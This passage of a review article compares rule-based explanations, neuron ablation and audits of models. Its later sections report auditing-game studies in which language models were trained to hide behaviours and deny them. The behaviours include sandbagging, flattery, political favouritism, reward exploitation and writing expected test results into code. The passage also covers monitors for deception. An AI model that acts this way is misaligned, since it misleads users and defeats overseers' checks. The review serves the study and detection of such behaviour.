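Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer moves information between tokens with attention heads. For the current token, a head gives each token so far a weight. The weights add up to one, and the head outputs a weighted average of information from those tokens.

Friedman and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They wanted to express each head's output features in terms of its input features, so they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head and used existing autoencoders with 24,576 features for the inputs.

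Two kinds of score make this possible, and both come directly from the weights. The value score of an input feature k is the amount by which it raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a token with k. The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly feature q at the current token directs the head towards tokens with feature k. Let x_t be the activations at the current token and x_i those at token i. The activation of the output feature is then

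σ( Σ_i a_i · Σ_k f_k(x_i) · value(k) ),

where σ turns negative numbers into zero and the weight a_i on token i is proportional to

exp( Σ_q Σ_k f_q(x_t) · f_k(x_i) · attention(q, k) ).

Apart from whatever the input autoencoder fails to reconstruct, this is the head's own computation in different terms. It becomes an approximation when Friedman and colleagues keep only a few of the about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. They take the 100 input features with the highest value scores and find the 100 current-token features that direct the most attention to each. They then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient, which estimates on a small set of texts how much each pair affects the output feature.

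A pair with two positive scores gives a skip-gram rule, under which the output feature becomes active if k occurs earlier and q occurs now. For one feature in the first layer, the best pair was "If" followed later by "then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132. This pair accounted for most of the feature's behaviour in the examples shown. Other features need a long list of such rules joined by "or". For instance, one feature that responds to writing about cars has separate rules for "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck".

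### Why conjunctions cannot express absence or counting

A skip-gram rule is an ordered conjunction of two conditions. But attention weights must add up to one, so a token can switch a feature off by drawing attention away from the token that would have activated it. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. One of their features activates at the end of web addresses, when the current token is "com" and "://" comes earlier. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws the attention and suppresses the feature.

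For example, suppose that at "com" the head gives relative weights of 2 to the start-of-text marker, 2 to each "://", 6 to each "twitter" and 0 to all other tokens. Suppose also that the value scores are 0 for the start-of-text marker, 1 for "://" and −0.5 for "twitter".

| Earlier tokens | Weighted average | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| "://" once | 2/4 = 0.50 | active |
| "://" once, "twitter" once | (2 − 3)/10 = −0.10 | inactive |
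| "://" twice, "twitter" once | (4 − 3)/12 = 0.08 | active |

The last row is a counting rule, in which the result depends on how often each token occurs. In GPT-2 small, Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times. They give only a few examples of counting and no estimate of how common it is.

A conjunction that only tests whether tokens are present cannot describe the second and third rows. Adding a token to a text can make such a conjunction true but never false, whereas adding "twitter" switches the feature off. Joining several conjunctions with "or" doesn't help, because adding a token can't make the combined rule false either. A condition such as "'://' occurs" is true whether the token occurs once or many times, so it cannot distinguish the last two rows. The rule language needs "not" for absence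 and a number, such as "at least two", for counting.

This limitation also applies to anchors for text, which name words that are present. For a model that relied on this feature, an anchor might contain "://" and "com", but it couldn't add "and 'twitter' does not occur". The anchor's precision would still look high as long as the sampler rarely inserted "twitter". Forms don't have this problem because every question has an answer, so a rule can include "no guarantor" as easily as "guarantor".

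To estimate how common absence rules are, Friedman and colleagues took the best skip-gram pair for each output feature and looked for a distractor, an input feature that draws more attention than the one in the rule and has a negative value score. They report that over a quarter of first-layer features have a distractor in one part of the paper, and over a third in another. Across all layers, most features had one, and the share was higher in later layers.

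A distractor found in the weights matters only if it occurs in real texts. Depending on the layer, between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and these had lower activations on average. For first-layer features, the researchers also inserted distractor tokens into texts that already matched a rule, and the average activation fell further with each copy they added. This supports the causal claim that the distractor suppresses the feature, which the examples alone could not establish.

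### How well the attention rules predict

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 random features from each head. For each feature, half of the test texts were those that activated it most strongly, and half were random texts in which it was inactive. The rules predicted that a feature would be active if any of its pairs occurred, so recall is the share of active cases that they predicted correctly.

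Adding pairs improved the approximation, and about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking pairs by gradient instead of by their scores gave higher recall with fewer pairs, but lower precision. Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules.

In the first layer, each input feature corresponds to particular tokens or positions, so a rule about features is also a rule about text. Later layers work with features computed by earlier layers. To state a later layer's rule in terms of words, an analyst has to substitute the rules from every layer below, which makes the list of rules longer and more complicated. GPT-2 also has multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) between its attention layers, and the method has no rules for these. Friedman and colleagues add that poor input features may be another cause of the decline.

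The test overstates the precision the rules would have in ordinary use, a limitation acknowledged in the paper's appendix. Its inactive texts are chosen at random, so few closely resemble the texts that activate a feature. It also contains as many active cases as inactive ones, although most features are rarely active. Suppose some rules fire on 90% of active cases and 5% of inactive ones. Their precision is 95% on a balanced test, but only about 15% if the feature is active on one token in a hundred.

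Even accurate rules may be too numerous to read. The autoencoders for GPT-2 small have about 295,000 output features in total, so 100 rules for each would come to more than 29 million. The rules also describe only when an output feature is active. The rule "If '://' and then 'com', feature 12 is active" doesn't describe how feature 12 affects the next word, and Friedman and colleagues leave that to other methods.

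Another way to describe an attention head is to write a short program that imitates it. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict which tokens a head attends to. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads of three models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The median overlap between predicted and actual attention reached 70% on a collection of simple stories.

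They then replaced a quarter of the heads with their best programs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. This is a stronger test than comparing outputs, because the rest of the model runs on what the programs produce. But earlier research found that removing many of a model's heads can do little harm, so the 16% is informative only when compared with the increase from removing the same heads.

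### MechaRule: finding neurons that matter for arithmetic

The attention rules describe what activates a feature. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, a method for finding rules that instead describe when a neuron affects the answer. MechaRule starts from a behaviour that a program can mark as a success or failure. In the arithmetic task, a model completes prompts such as "17 + 45 =", which use numbers from 0 to 299 and the four basic operations.

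MechaRule first learns rules from the model's behaviour alone. A language model compares the model's successes with its failures and proposes yes-or-no conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A rule learner then combines the useful conditions into rules that predict which prompts the model will answer correctly.

The next step is to find neurons whose ablation changes the answers. Sovrano and colleagues use "neuron" for one number in the output of an MLP layer. In the smaller of their two Qwen2 models there are 43,008 candidates. Ablating every candidate separately would be expensive, so MechaRule ablates large groups, in the same way that a laboratory can pool blood samples and test individuals only if the pool is positive. If ablating a group changes few answers, the program discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group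 in two and tests each half. With N candidates of which k matter, an ideal search needs a number of tests proportional to

k · log(N/k) + k.

In one example, the researchers took prompts that Qwen2-7B had answered correctly and ablated 475 neurons in an early layer, which made almost every answer wrong. Ablating only one half of the group left more than 80% of the answers correct, so the other half was responsible for most of the errors. The search ended at a single neuron whose ablation alone left at most 3% of the answers correct.

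Pooling works well here because one neuron accounts for the effect of the group. It fails when a neuron changes answers alone but not in a group, because the program then discards the group too early.

Finally, MechaRule learns a separate rule for each neuron it finds, to predict which answers change when the neuron is ablated. These rules have the same form as the one for the stored result in the loan program. Sovrano and colleagues score them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses unrelated to the outcome. They count a rule as high-quality if it reaches 0.70 on held-out prompts. A rule can reach 0.70 by being right 85% of the time if the ablation changes half of the answers, or with a precision and recall of 73% if it changes one in ten. This threshold is much less demanding than the 95% precision usually required of an anchor.

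The table shows the arithmetic results. The last two columns show how many of the neurons found by an exhaustive search were also found by MechaRule. For this search, the researchers started from one behavioural rule per model and ablated every candidate neuron individually.

| Model | Correct answers | Neurons found | With a high-quality rule | Recall: neurons that break correct answers | Recall: neurons that fix wrong answers |
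|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 120 of 160 | 11 of 168 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 38 of 38 | 3 of 23 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 298 of 398 | 10 of 16 |

In these checks, the group search needed at most about 4% as many ablations as the exhaustive search. It found all 89 neurons whose ablation broke at least half of the correct answers in one of the two groups of prompts, but only 24 of the 207 neurons whose ablation corrected mistakes. The method is much better at finding neurons that correct answers depend on than at finding neurons that cause errors.

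Across all its settings, MechaRule located 1,749 neurons, and 399 of them had a high-quality rule on held-out prompts. For the remaining neurons, more than three quarters of the total, the researchers knew that the neuron mattered but had no good rule for when it did. The share with high-quality rules was higher in arithmetic, at 241 of 485 neurons.

The neuron total can include neurons with measured effects below 20%, because the program keeps a neuron if the upper confidence limit on its effect reaches 20%. One neuron on the list changed at most 11% of answers in either group of test prompts. The count of 114 rules for Qwen2-7B is puzzling, because only 41 reached 0.70 when the researchers fitted and scored rules on all the prompts together. Scoring rules on the data used to fit them should make a high score easier to reach. Some of the 114 may have reached 0.70 because of the particular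 prompts in the held-out set.

### Unfaithful rules and the choice of prompts

Sovrano and colleagues also tested whether the search depends on starting from a faithful rule. In one comparison, they shuffled the records of success and failure before learning the rules, which produced fake rules unrelated to the model's behaviour. In another, they used no rule and split the prompts by how similar the model's internal activations were. In most versions they chose test prompts that covered the range of those activations, but in one they chose them at random. The table gives totals for all settings.

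| How the prompts were split | Neurons with any rule | Rules reaching 0.70 | Rules reaching 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By learned rules | 1,486 | 399 | 58 |
| By activations, without a rule | 1,211 | 342 | 54 |
| By learned rules, random test prompts | 1,170 | 258 | 41 |
| By fake rules | 242 | 124 | 29 |

Neurons were much harder to locate with unfaithful rules. When the search used fake rules, it ended with about a sixth as many neurons that had any rule. This suggests that a rule learned from a network's behaviour can carry some information about its mechanism, although agreement with the outputs doesn't prove that the rule describes a mechanism.

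A good rule adds only a little to what the activations already provide. The comparison with fake rules makes the benefit look larger because a bad rule harms the search. Splitting the prompts without any rule still led to 342 high-quality rules, compared with 399 when a rule was used. Choosing the test prompts at random reduced the number by more than that.

### What ablation leaves open

A neuron may not do arithmetic even if ablating it breaks nearly every answer. It could instead carry something the model needs for any sensible output. Only nine of the 135 neurons in Qwen2-7B also mattered in a second, unrelated task, which is evidence against this explanation for most of them but doesn't show what any particular neuron does.

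The result also depends on the replacement value. Sovrano and colleagues normally replaced an activation with its average. When they used the closest value that the model had produced, the number of neurons with rules in Qwen2-7B fell from 135 to 50. Some of the original 135 may therefore have mattered only because the average was an unusual value for the later layers to receive. The replacement values in the stricter test could still come from different prompts, so together they could form a combination that the model never produces.

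Different measures of importance also select different neurons. In Qwen2-7B, a gradient-based score placed 37 of the 50 most important neurons for arithmetic in layer 27 and none in layers 3 and 4, whereas ablation placed 42 of its top 50 in layers 3 and 4. The gradient may favour neurons close to the output, while ablation also finds early neurons that later layers depend on.

The rules can only use conditions that the language model and the researchers thought of. If a neuron matters when the sum requires carrying a digit, and no condition mentions carrying, the learned rule can only use an imperfect substitute, such as a range of results. As in the loan example, even a perfect rule for when a neuron matters would be consistent with more than one mechanism. Sovrano and colleagues accept this and claim only that the neurons are necessary under ablation.

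Their largest model has 7 billion parameters, and GPT-2 small is far smaller. Neither study shows that the same kinds of rules would be accurate, or short enough to read, for the models that companies now deploy.

### The dispute over single neurons

Rules about neurons are easier to justify if each neuron has an identifiable role. In 2026 several researchers argued that most neurons do, contrary to the view that had led the field to sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations the analyst includes and on what counts as one job.

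Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by what activates it or by what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that is active for questions about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and about the author of the fourth Gospel, John the Evangelist. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to answer "John". A rule for when this neuron is active would have to join two unrelated conditions with "or", although its effect can be described in one word. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

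In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. As in the test of the attention rules, random text contains few passages that almost fit the description but do not make the neuron fire. The researchers also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers, where it uses selected groups of neurons for each token, raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

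*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published anonymously by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Individual neurons may still be understandable, which inneratom-ai plan to test separately, but an explanation of one predicted token could involve hundreds of thousands of them, too many for a short rule.

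The dispute is about the units inside MLP layers, but MechaRule's neurons are the outputs of those layers, and each output combines contributions from many units. So even if nearly every unit has a single function, the neurons in MechaRule's rules may not.

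## What rules and internal evidence each give an auditor

An auditor often wants to know whether a model depends on a particular feature, such as race, or has a flaw that its owner hasn't noticed or would rather hide. She rarely needs a full account of the model. She has to work with a limited number of queries, usually without seeing the model's weights.

### Testing whether one feature matters

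Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, turn the question about a single feature into a mathematical problem. They consider pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, and call a pair responsive if the model gives its two members different classes. The model's sensitivity to the feature is

s = P( a randomly drawn pair is responsive ).

The loan model approves an application if (I and N) or G. For each of its four features, there are eight pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. A pair is responsive if the model approves one application and rejects the other. Six pairs are responsive for the guarantor (G), two for income (I), two for the default record (N) and none for home ownership.

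The auditor answers "yes" if she concludes that the feature matters and "no" otherwise. Yadav and colleagues require that

P( "yes" ) ≥ 1 − δ whenever s > ε

P( "no" ) = 1 whenever s = 0.

The simplest way to meet this standard is to query random pairs until one is responsive. If a feature affects 1% of pairs, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding one. This works for any model and needs no explanations, so explanations help only if they reduce the number of queries.

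An auditor cannot answer every question about a model by querying it. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must either both have the property or both lack it. An auditor can test with queries whether a model is sensitive to a feature, but not whether the bank runs the two-step loan program or the scorecard, because both make the same decisions.

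### What anchors add to the predictions

In *XAudit*, the model's owner answers each query with a class and an explanation. The auditor knows the model's type. Yadav and colleagues assume that the owner is truthful and, for simplicity, that every anchor has 100% precision.

An anchor is more useful to an auditor when its thresholds are close to the model's own. Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns more than £40,000, and the auditor knows only that there is some minimum income. When the bank approves an applicant who earns £60,000, she learns that the minimum is no higher than £60,000. The anchor "income of at least £60,000" is correct but adds nothing to what she knows. The anchor "income of at least £42,000" is also correct, and from it she learns that the minimum is no higher than £42,000.

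With several features, a linear classifier computes

f(x) = sign( w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + b ),

and feature i matters only if its weight w_i is not zero. For their analysis of anchors, Yadav and colleagues set b to zero. Multiplying all of an input's features by the same positive number then never changes its class, so an anchor that covers only such multiples adds nothing to the prediction. With anchors this unhelpful, their auditor needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to d · log(1/ε), the same rate as without explanations.

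Typical anchors are more useful. Yadav and colleagues simulated them as boxes of a fixed size around each query, and gave the auditor up to 30 extra labelled points from each box. On the income data, she could estimate the model's weights more accurately with less than half as many queries. However, the experiment used only points with the same class as the query, so the extra labels were never wrong. With a precision of 95%, a set of 30 extra points would contain at least one wrong label 79% of the time. An algorithm that rules out every model inconsistent with its labels could then rule out the model being audited.

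Counterfactual explanations, which give the closest input with a different class, are far more useful for linear models. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least £50,000, and also records age. For an applicant with an income of £40,000 and savings of £30,000, the closest refusal is someone of the same age with just under £30,000 and £20,000. The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the changes are proportional to the weights, and a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. One query is therefore enough to test whether the model uses any given feature.

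Yadav and colleagues explained each decision of a decision tree by the path to its leaf, which is a conjunctive rule. In one tree with 1,158 nodes, trained on the income data, their auditor needed ten queries on average to find that the tree used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. But she stops as soon as gender appears on a path. To show that gender affects any decision, she would still need a responsive pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in gender but get different decisions.

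If the owner might lie about the explanations, anchors lose their advantage. The auditor can check an anchor's stated precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it, but checking it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples, by the bound that Yadav and colleagues use. Detecting a feature that affects 1% of random pairs takes only 300 pairs. Yadav and colleagues recommend testing without anchors when the owner is likely to lie.

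### When an anchor narrows down the possible models

The auditor of a complicated model can't assume that it is linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what she learns from an explanation if she knows only that the model belongs to some family of functions. Once she has seen the prediction for one input, the candidates are all the functions in the family that make the same prediction. The explanation may exclude some of them. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining candidates are less able to fit random labels, which they measure with the Rademacher complexity:

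R_n = E[ max over g of (1/n) Σ σ_i g(x_i) ].

Here x_1 to x_n are random inputs, each σ_i is a random label of +1 or −1, and g is a candidate that outputs a score between −1 and 1. The sign of the score gives the class. If the candidates can match any set of labels, the complexity is 1.

Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor with a precision of 1 and positive coverage is informative even if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Every remaining candidate must give the anchor's class to all inputs the anchor covers, so none can match an opposite label there. If the anchor covers 10% of inputs, then on average 5% of the random labels will fall in that region and have the opposite sign. A candidate can score at most about 0 on those labels instead of 1, so the complexity falls from 1 to 0.95.

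This can fail if the precision is even slightly below 1. For any 1,000 random inputs that satisfy an anchor with 95% precision, a deep enough tree can put each input in its own leaf, with leaves so small that together they have almost no effect on the precision. The tree can assign any class to each of these leaves and adjust its predictions in the rest of the region to make the precision exactly 95%. The anchor is therefore compatible with every possible pattern of predictions on the 1,000 inputs, and the complexity remains 1.

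Lower-precision anchors become informative again if the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves. If it needs all of them to fit the random labels, it has none left to adjust its precision. A bank could therefore make its 95% anchors informative by disclosing a limit on its tree's depth. Günther and colleagues recommend that developers either disclose this kind of information or provide explanations that cover a whole region.

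They also conclude that without such assurances nobody can deduce any tangible information from current local explanations, and they doubt that these explanations are suitable for audits under the EU's AI Act. The theorem only partly supports the first conclusion. If a truthful anchor has a precision of 95%, a loan officer can use it to predict decisions for similar applicants and be right 95% of the time. But she cannot rule out that the model treats a small group of people differently, and auditors are often looking for such a group.

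### What a proof adds

A proved rule with positive coverage has precision 1, so it is informative no matter how complicated the model is. A rule that fixes the exact value of a continuous feature has zero coverage in this sense, which is another reason to widen exact values into intervals.

A proof can also show that a feature matters. Suppose a minimal proved rule for an approval includes home ownership. Without that condition the rule would be insufficient, so there is a possible tenant who meets all the other conditions and is refused. If we change only the tenant's home-ownership answer to "yes", the whole rule applies and the model must approve. The two applications are a responsive pair. Every feature in a minimal proved rule therefore affects the model's decision for at least one possible input, which an anchor does not guarantee.

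Proved rules can also show that a feature never matters. Four rules are enough for the loan model:

- if guarantor, then approved
- if high income and no past default, then approved
- if low income and no guarantor, then refused
- if past default and no guarantor, then refused

Together, the rules cover all 16 combinations of features, and none includes home ownership, so home ownership cannot affect any decision. Testing random pairs could show only that this is very likely. For a model with many features, a complete set of rules may be far too long to compute.

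### Planted flaws in clinical models

To find out how well an auditor does on realistic models, researchers can plant flaws and see whether she finds them. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this with data from a trial of more than 19,000 stroke patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They then made three flawed copies of each of the eight models, with one flaw per copy:

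- The model underestimated the risk for patients who met two or three conditions, such as being over a certain age and having an irregular heartbeat. The flaw lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- The model reversed the effect of an established risk factor. For example, one model treated drowsiness as a good sign.
- The model's log-odds jumped up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment in the trial.

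The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model that could run code and query the models it audited but could not see inside them. Its instructions described the three kinds of problem without mentioning that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each of the 32 models three times, and the median audit took 16 minutes.

The audits found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. They found every underestimated group and every jump. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed risk factor, which was missed in every run. A program written for the task found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang knew which kinds to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

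False alarms were a bigger issue than missed flaws. The audits reported 1,132 problems, of which Liu and Yang could check 1,089. They had expected at most 10% to fail the check, but 60% did. Most of the failures described a real effect smaller than the threshold of 0.25 in log-odds, and some described an effect that held only for a minority of patients. They could not find the remaining 164, 15% of those they checked, in the model at all.

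In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was first on the list of problems. This ranking helps only if the auditor already knows that the model has a serious flaw, because 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem. In 11 of those runs, Liu and Yang could not find the first listed problem in the model.

Conjunctive rules define the underestimated groups, but the errors they describe are in the predicted risk, not the predicted class. An anchor could easily miss such an error. Suppose a hospital classes patients with a predicted risk above 50% as likely to die. If the flaw lowers a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 8%, neither the predicted class nor the anchor's precision changes.

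In six further runs, the auditor had the weights of the two clean neural networks. It wrote a formula to imitate each network, and the formulas accounted for an average of 95.1% of the variation in the networks' log-odds, compared with 94.7% when it could only query the networks. Since neither network had a planted flaw, these runs cannot show whether the weights help an auditor find one.

In a companion study, *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this with simulated patients. They trained a network with 209 weights on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. When GPT-6 Astra could run code, it found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three with queries alone. On an unbiased network, it raised a false alarm in one of three runs with the weights and in none without them. When it had the weights but couldn't run code, it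 found the group in two of three runs under the better of two sets of instructions.

Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to run code mattered more than access to the weights. However, the networks had at most 20 inputs, and each condition had only three runs. An auditor can query a network with 20 inputs much more thoroughly than a language model, which could receive a far larger range of texts.

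Correcting the bias required the weights, since an auditor cannot repair a network by querying it. Even with the weights and the code tool, GPT-6 Astra corrected the bias imperfectly. It was asked to raise the affected group's log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. It raised them by about 1.5 but also changed other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average.

It is also harder to choose good queries for text than for a form. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the words an explanation marks as important preserve a language model's answer better than random words do. They tried both deleting the other words and replacing them with words from other texts. In five of 28 comparisons, only one of the two methods gave evidence that the explanation was faithful. An auditor of a language model should therefore check any result with more than one way of altering the text.

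### Language models with hidden behaviours

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor may never try one that triggers a hidden behaviour, and training can also make the model output false denials when asked about it. Internal evidence could therefore be more valuable for auditing a language model than for auditing a small clinical network.

Researchers test this in auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and others try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues found that a team could not reliably identify models trained to hide their abilities. They found methods using the models' activations more promising than questioning the models, but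 these methods also produced false alarms.

A game with human teams is difficult to repeat, because players who know the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead, which let them compare many tools on the same models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of that training.

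The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many varied passages, which the target model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Two other tools that generated varied inputs automatically reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

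The tools with access to internals were less successful. They included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations. Other tools changed the model's activations to encourage honesty or confession. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced the overall rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

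Internal tools helped a lot in some cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that generated varied inputs. Another hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped to find it, but a tool that made the model write messages as the user revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies.

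A low success rate doesn't prove the internal evidence was missing, because the investigator may have failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have connected those features to the cheating.

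Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. If so, the benchmark may overstate how well internal tools would work on other models.

### Why companies still invest in internal tools

Given these results, an auditor with limited time might reasonably start with queries. The argument for internal tools is that queries may become less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. For example, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

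Anthropic's interpretability team has also become less ambitious about complete explanations. For years, its main aim was to understand every mechanism in a neural network, but this has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was concentrating on safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

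Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with experiments.

These aims don't require a complete account of a model. To monitor for deception, for instance, a company needs a signal that appears when the model deceives and rarely at other times. It can use such a signal without knowing how the model computes it. That makes a monitor easier to build, but it also means a successful one doesn't show that anyone understands the mechanism.

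### Rules and mechanistic tools compared

The table separates rules found through queries from proved rules, because they need different access and offer different guarantees.

| | Rules found through queries | Proved rules | Mechanistic tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Predictions | The model's formula or weights | Weights and activations, usually with the ability to change them |
| Cost | From under a second to about nine minutes per anchor; about 16 minutes per clinical audit | From under a second to several hours per rule | Often a tool built for each model, then many runs of the model |
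| Largest model in these tests | 8 billion parameters for anchors | 17 million parameters, for small changes to the input only | 70 billion parameters |
| Guarantee | For anchors, a minimum precision on the sampled inputs, with a stated confidence | The same class for every input that the proof covers | None beyond the inputs and interventions tested |
| Flaws found | All eight underestimated groups in the clinical models, in every run | Counterexamples to most anchors on four of five data sets | Opposition to AI regulation, in up to 14 of 16 runs |
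| Flaws missed | For anchors, rare exceptions and errors in risk that don't change the class | No results with planted flaws | Favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers |

The entries for flaws found can't be compared as success rates, because the clinical auditor's instructions described the three kinds of flaw in the models, while the AuditBench investigator did not know what kind of behaviour it was looking for. The clinical results also show how well a language model can find a rule through queries, so they don't carry over to the anchors algorithm.

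A company can influence either kind of evidence about its model. Fairwashing shows how a company can choose rules that make its model look good, and a company also decides whether outsiders can see the model's activations. But anyone who can query the real model can look for exceptions to a rule, while checking a claim about the model's internals requires the same access to those internals as making the claim.

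No study described here tested rule methods and mechanistic tools on the same models with the same planted flaws. AuditBench did not include anchors or proved rules. The clinical study compared queries with a purpose-written program and did not use tools such as sparse autoencoders. The experiments on MechaRule and attention rules measured how well rules described parts of a network, not whether they helped anyone find a flaw.

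Rules and internal evidence could be compared directly on a small network. Liu and Yang's network with the hidden bias had 16 hidden units. In a version with ReLU units, researchers could prove rules with a solver, sample predictions with the anchors algorithm, and ablate every unit. They could also plant the same bias in several networks that compute their predictions differently. Whether queries reveal the bias should then depend only on the networks' outputs, while ablation results could differ between networks.
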